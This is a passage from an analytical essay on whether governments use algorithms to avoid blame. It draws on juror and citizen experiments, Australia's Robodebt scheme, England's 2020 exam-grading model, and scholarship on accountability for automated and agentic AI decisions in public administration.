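Formal proceedings can also make people divide blame when they otherwise would not have to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases about harm involving generative AI. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that the law does not allow fault to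 be assigned to the system and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the victim or the user rather than all going to the deploying company. These were private disputes, but an inquiry into a government system would also have to decide who should take the blame that people had first placed on the software.

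### Blaming the public body

Most of these experiments measure how people judge an individual. Two recent ones measured how citizens judge a whole public organisation, and their results conflict. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. This agrees with Ozer's finding that technology gives no special protection.

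Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, found the opposite among 1,098 Chinese citizens. Respondents blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or helped to make it. The two experiments differ in country and in the kind of failure. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and two studies aren't enough to tell which does. People may forgive a machine's mistake more readily than its discrimination, or Dutch and Chinese citizens may expect different things of their governments.

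In the Dutch experiment, respondents also assigned more responsibility to a public body when it had developed the discriminatory algorithm itself than when the algorithm came from outside, which fits Hood's account of agency strategies. A county that buys its risk score from a company may therefore avoid some blame, but more because a company is involved than because the county uses software. This is the familiar advantage of contracting out, which an agency could seek without automating anything.

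### What officials expect

Officials can act on a mistaken belief that an algorithm will protect them from blame, because they do not read these experiments before deciding whether to use one. They may also care more about blame from superiors, prosecutors or journalists than from the general public that researchers survey. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system's warning that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable if he was wrong.

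Other evidence suggests that people are not eager to shift blame to machines. In the puzzle experiment, 56% of participants delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Their choice depended instead on how badly they thought they had done on the puzzles. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine making staffing decisions. If they wanted to avoid blame, they should have been more willing to let an algorithm choose whom to dismiss than whom to promote. They were somewhat more willing, depending on whether they had tested the algorithm first and how much they trusted it. Their general dislike of algorithms influenced them more than any wish to avoid blame.

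Fear of blame can also be a reason to avoid algorithms. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advice to an algorithm's, which makes sense if people place more responsibility on a human adviser than on an algorithm. Ozer and colleagues report that several American jurisdictions have dropped their contracts for risk scores or policing software as public scrutiny increased. In Hood's terms this looks like abstinence, although officials may also have concluded that the products were inaccurate or biased.

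Galdames (2023), in *Of rules and trust*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether accountability makes public servants wary of algorithms. He interviewed officials at different levels of Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to decide who is eligible for pensions and other benefits. As he expected, officials had less discretion, could not see how the algorithms worked and were unsure who had authority over them, and he found that this led to blame avoidance. But the officials who felt most personally accountable favoured automating decisions. Galdames suggests that strict evaluations and audits gave them a reason to trust algorithms they could not inspect themselves.

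## How far does blame avoidance explain resistance to clear responsibility for automated harms?

Governments often leave it unclear who must answer when an automated decision harms someone. This results in diffused accountability, where many people contributed to the decision and it is hard to make any one of them answer for it. Officials may benefit from this, but that does not prove they intended it.

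In an objection to *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz argues that a researcher trying to show that officials are avoiding blame must either discover their real motives, which they have reason to hide, or infer them from the results. The inference is weak because an agency head who delegates to specialists in the hope of better decisions creates the same structure as one who wants someone else to blame. Hood replies that a reform can serve both purposes. This helps in judging whether the reform is good, but it does not explain why officials resist clear responsibility. The remedy depends on the explanation, because training may correct incompetence but will not stop officials from protecting themselves.

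### Rival explanations

Each of the common alternatives leads to expectations that researchers can compare with what officials did.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main cause | What would suggest blame avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Many contributors and opaque software | Officials cannot explain the decision even when they try | Officials understand the decision but withhold the explanation |
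| Cost-cutting | Officials drop a system that stops saving money | Officials defend it after the savings have gone |
| Fear of legal liability | Officials hide whatever could support a claim for damages | Officials also hide embarrassing facts that carry no legal risk |
| Trade secrecy | Officials withhold only what the supplier owns | Officials withhold their own records too |
| Incompetence | Officials correct mistakes when someone points them out | Officials persist after warnings and conceal the warnings |

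Several of these explanations can be true at once. Fear of liability is the hardest to separate from fear of blame, because a court that awards damages may also publicly find someone at fault. The main difference is that damages usually come out of public funds, while blame threatens an officeholder's own career.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test because investigators could read what officials wrote at the time. The Department of Human Services piloted the scheme in 2015 and launched it fully in September 2016, to recover welfare overpayments. A later government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can demand evidence. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints commissioner Catherine Holmes's overview.

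Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch between the two, or simply confirmed the tax office's figure, the software spread the pay evenly over the period.

Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year. She claims benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight when spread over all 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no job. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by (1,000 − 300) × 0.5 = A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 in total, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty.

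Before Robodebt, staff had checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Under the scheme, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Casey and Maley (2025), in *Robodebt and the limits of learning*, put the scheme's final cost to the government at A$565 million and note several reported suicides.

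Opaque technology explains little of this resistance. The law professor Elise Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024), cites the view that dividing annual income by 26 "scarcely qualifies as an algorithm". Recipients could not tell how the department had calculated their debts only because the notices did not explain it. Trade secrecy also explains little, since the department's own staff devised the method.

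### Why Robodebt began and why it continued

Cost-cutting explains Robodebt's launch better than blame avoidance does. The government expected the budget package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the department would assess income the same way as before.

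Casey and Maley, drawing on the commission's findings, call the fundamental cause "over-responsiveness", meaning that senior officials were too eager to deliver what ministers wanted. This explanation competes with blame avoidance, because an official who misleads Cabinet to please a minister takes a personal risk. An official mainly concerned with self-protection would have insisted on including the legal warning in the proposal.

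Blame avoidance explains more of what happened after January 2017, when the press ran many stories about false debts. According to the commission's overview, the Department of Social Services obtained a new internal legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave this opinion to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and held back the 2014 warning. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the warning with an untrue account of how they had dealt with it. The Ombudsman's report did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers then cited the report against their critics.

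Members of a tribunal that reviews benefit decisions ruled several times that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts from other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not refer the rulings for possible appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018, a law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. That department never had the opinion finalised or acted on it.

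The commission also made findings about motive. InQld's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports the commission's conclusion that one government lawyer did not advise executives about the legal risk because she knew they did not want the advice. The commission found that Renée Leon, who headed Human Services from 2017, took some actions in a test case that were "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of the scheme".

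Incompetence can explain why the software sometimes deleted details of people's earnings, but not why officials misled the Ombudsman. Cost-cutting is a weaker explanation for the later years, because it became clear that the scheme would never save what the government had promised. Fear of liability remains a serious rival to blame avoidance. Admitting that averaging was unlawful would oblige the government to repay hundreds of millions of dollars, and it announced refunds only after its chief legal adviser warned that it would lose a class action. Officials would have wanted to keep the question out of court whether they were protecting public money or their careers.

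Some conduct is hard to explain by financial motives. Shah's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* (2023) describes a campaign to deter victims from speaking out by giving their personal information to journalists. In Hood's terms, this is a presentational strategy of attacking the accuser.

### What ministers and officials said of each other

Bant recounts that ministers at the hearings said they had not understood the scheme or that officials had not fully briefed them. Morrison called it "distressing" that senior officials had not passed on the legal advice. Holmes attributed that failure to the pressure Morrison and the government had put on officials to deliver savings. Senior officials said they had lacked the knowledge or expertise to understand the scheme, and one former department head admitted to a "lack of curiosity" about whether it was lawful. Bant observes that people would rather confess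 to extraordinary incompetence than admit they had acted knowingly.

The commission also found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the scheme with statistics that he knew could not be right. The Goulburn Post reports that he responded by taking credit for obtaining the legal advice and closing the scheme, but Leon had testified that he at first dismissed her calls to end it. The inquiry's findings could be accurate and still help the new government, which had its own reasons to publicise its opponents' failures. Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted Holmes's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism".

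Even this much evidence did not settle what individuals intended. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports the commission's finding that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services when the scheme began, knew it was illegal and failed to act. In March 2026, however, the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people referred by the royal commission, including Campbell and Morrison. It found that two other former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

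Bant proposes to avoid this difficulty by judging the organisation instead of its members. If a cook claims to follow a cake recipe but keeps making and serving pancakes, we can conclude that the cook means to make pancakes. Robodebt was bound to produce false debts because people on benefits often have irregular incomes, yet the government kept its core unchanged for years. Bant infers that the purpose was to raise revenue. The same reasoning could apply to blame avoidance, since the departments repeatedly kept unfavourable rulings and advice out of public view. But this shows only what the organisation's habits achieved, and individual officials may have followed them out of loyalty, inertia or fear.

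### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 the government closed England's schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled A-levels, the exams that most universities use to choose students. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the overall pattern of grades similar to earlier years. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject.

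For larger groups, Ofqual's model used the ranking and ignored the predicted grades. It started from the grades the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for differences in pupils' earlier exam results. It then assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If the model allotted a class of 20 pupils 10% A grades, 40% Bs and 50% Cs, the top two pupils got an A, the next eight a B and the last ten a C, even if their teacher had expected five As. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

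On 13 August, pupils learned that the model had lowered nearly 40% of their teachers' grades. Four days later, after protests, the government let pupils have the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, then told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, had resigned the day before, and Johnson replaced the education department's most senior official, Jonathan Slater. Williamson stayed in office for another year.

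The model did roughly what Williamson had asked for, although Johnson's remark implied that it had escaped control. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that the decision to use a statistical model had been the minister's. Opacity is again a poor explanation, since Ofqual published a long account of its method on results day. Teachers' grades also needed adjusting for a legitimate reason, as they were generous enough to put pupils from other years at a disadvantage.

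Ofqual had already regulated exams for a decade, so nobody created it to take the blame for this failure. Blame avoidance may explain how politicians spoke about the regulator and the algorithm in August 2020, but it doesn't explain why either existed. The outcome was the reverse of 2002, when the education minister resigned after dismissing the head of an earlier exam regulator.

### Is the gap in responsibility real?

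Both cases involved simple methods, so they provide little evidence about software that is hard to understand. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the public administration scholar Madalina Busuioc argues that such software obstructs accountability even when nobody means to hide anything. Machine learning systems can be too complex for even their designers to interpret, and suppliers may keep the workings of simpler ones secret. In one Wisconsin case, a judge referred to a COMPAS risk score when sentencing a man to six years in prison, although neither the court nor the defendant knew how the supplier had calculated it. The state's supreme court held that using the score did not violate his rights.

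Busuioc doesn't think these obstacles excuse officials. Managers who buy a system remain responsible for choosing one their staff can explain. They often have a choice, since researchers found that models using two or three facts about a defendant predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS does with its 137.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a similar problem as "imperfect delegation". They imagine a public employee who rates job applicants with software. Her managers have trained her badly and given her little time, so she uses the software for jobs it does not suit. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, she can answer honestly, but her answer is worthless because she does not understand the rating. The applicant has no right to question the managers who put her in that position. Loi and Spielkamp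 stress that this can happen without AI, and that opaque models only make it more likely.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject the idea that AI makes such gaps inevitable. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat an AI system as able to bear it. They attribute ethics sinks to decisions about the design of the software and the organisation around it. In their view, an agency can avoid them by keeping a clear line of human responsibility, ensuring that staff can check the system's output, and using AI only where it does not weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law and provide stability. Staff can check the output without understanding how the software works internally. If it marks the points on which two documents disagree, for example,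 a person can read the documents and see whether the software is right.

These positions are closer than they look, because the employee in Loi and Spielkamp's example faces a real obstacle that her managers could have prevented. But checking is harder than Schmitz and Bryson's example suggests when the output is a prediction, such as a bail score. No one can tell from a single case whether the prediction was sound, so the agency should do the checking, not the judge.

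In *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, Burke (2026), a British civil servant, extends the worry to AI systems that pursue a broad goal on their own. Burke warns that when such a system disadvantages a group of people, there may be "no single decision to challenge". Schmitz and Bryson could answer that someone still chose the goal and allowed the system to act on it.

Even if Schmitz and Bryson are right, a badly designed organisation is not evidence of a wish to escape blame. They also describe a more innocent reason for spreading responsibility. Hood and Martin Lodge argued in 2006 that civil servants accept a bargain in which they give up some freedom of action in return for secure jobs and less individual responsibility. On that view, an official who objects to being named as personally responsible for an algorithm may be defending the terms on which public servants have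 long worked.

### Would disclosure and liability rules help?

In his 2007 article on transparency, Hood warned that when officials fear blame, rules meant to make government more open can have no effect, cause unwanted side effects or do the opposite of what was intended. He suggested that serious cases may call for something other than the "bureaucratic" kind of transparency.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them about disclosure. It recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. Publication alone could easily have no effect. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced wrong debts, and the department continued for almost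 three more years. The commission also recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions, which would not rely on officials to disclose problems voluntarily.

Another recommendation would give officials three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they had not. This would have covered the law firm's 2018 draft, but it also gives officials who fear the answer a reason not to ask for written advice. The commission also wanted to end the automatic confidentiality of Cabinet documents, which might lead ministers to put less in writing. Either response would be the kind of reverse effect Hood predicted. A likely side effect is that officials would write records mainly to protect themselves.

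Rules that require an agency to name a responsible person have a different weakness, which is that the agency can name someone junior. Schmitz and Bryson would require that person to have real discretion as well as something to lose. Leaders can also avoid sanctions by leaving their posts. Bant notes that investigators found 12 public servants had breached the code of conduct over Robodebt, but the former agency heads among them faced no sanction because they no longer held those posts. The royal commission recommended changing the law so that former heads could face disciplinary findings.

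Legislators could instead make AI developers liable when their systems harm people. Victims could then sue the developer without first working out which official was at fault.

A law of this kind would probably not have helped in either case above, because public bodies devised both methods and the harm came mostly from software working as they intended. It could also give agencies a new reason to buy systems from outside suppliers, who would then share the legal responsibility. Developers might respond by defining the approved uses of their products narrowly, so that they could blame failures on the agency. They might also record less about known faults, although a law could make those faults harder to hide by placing government evaluators inside the companies.
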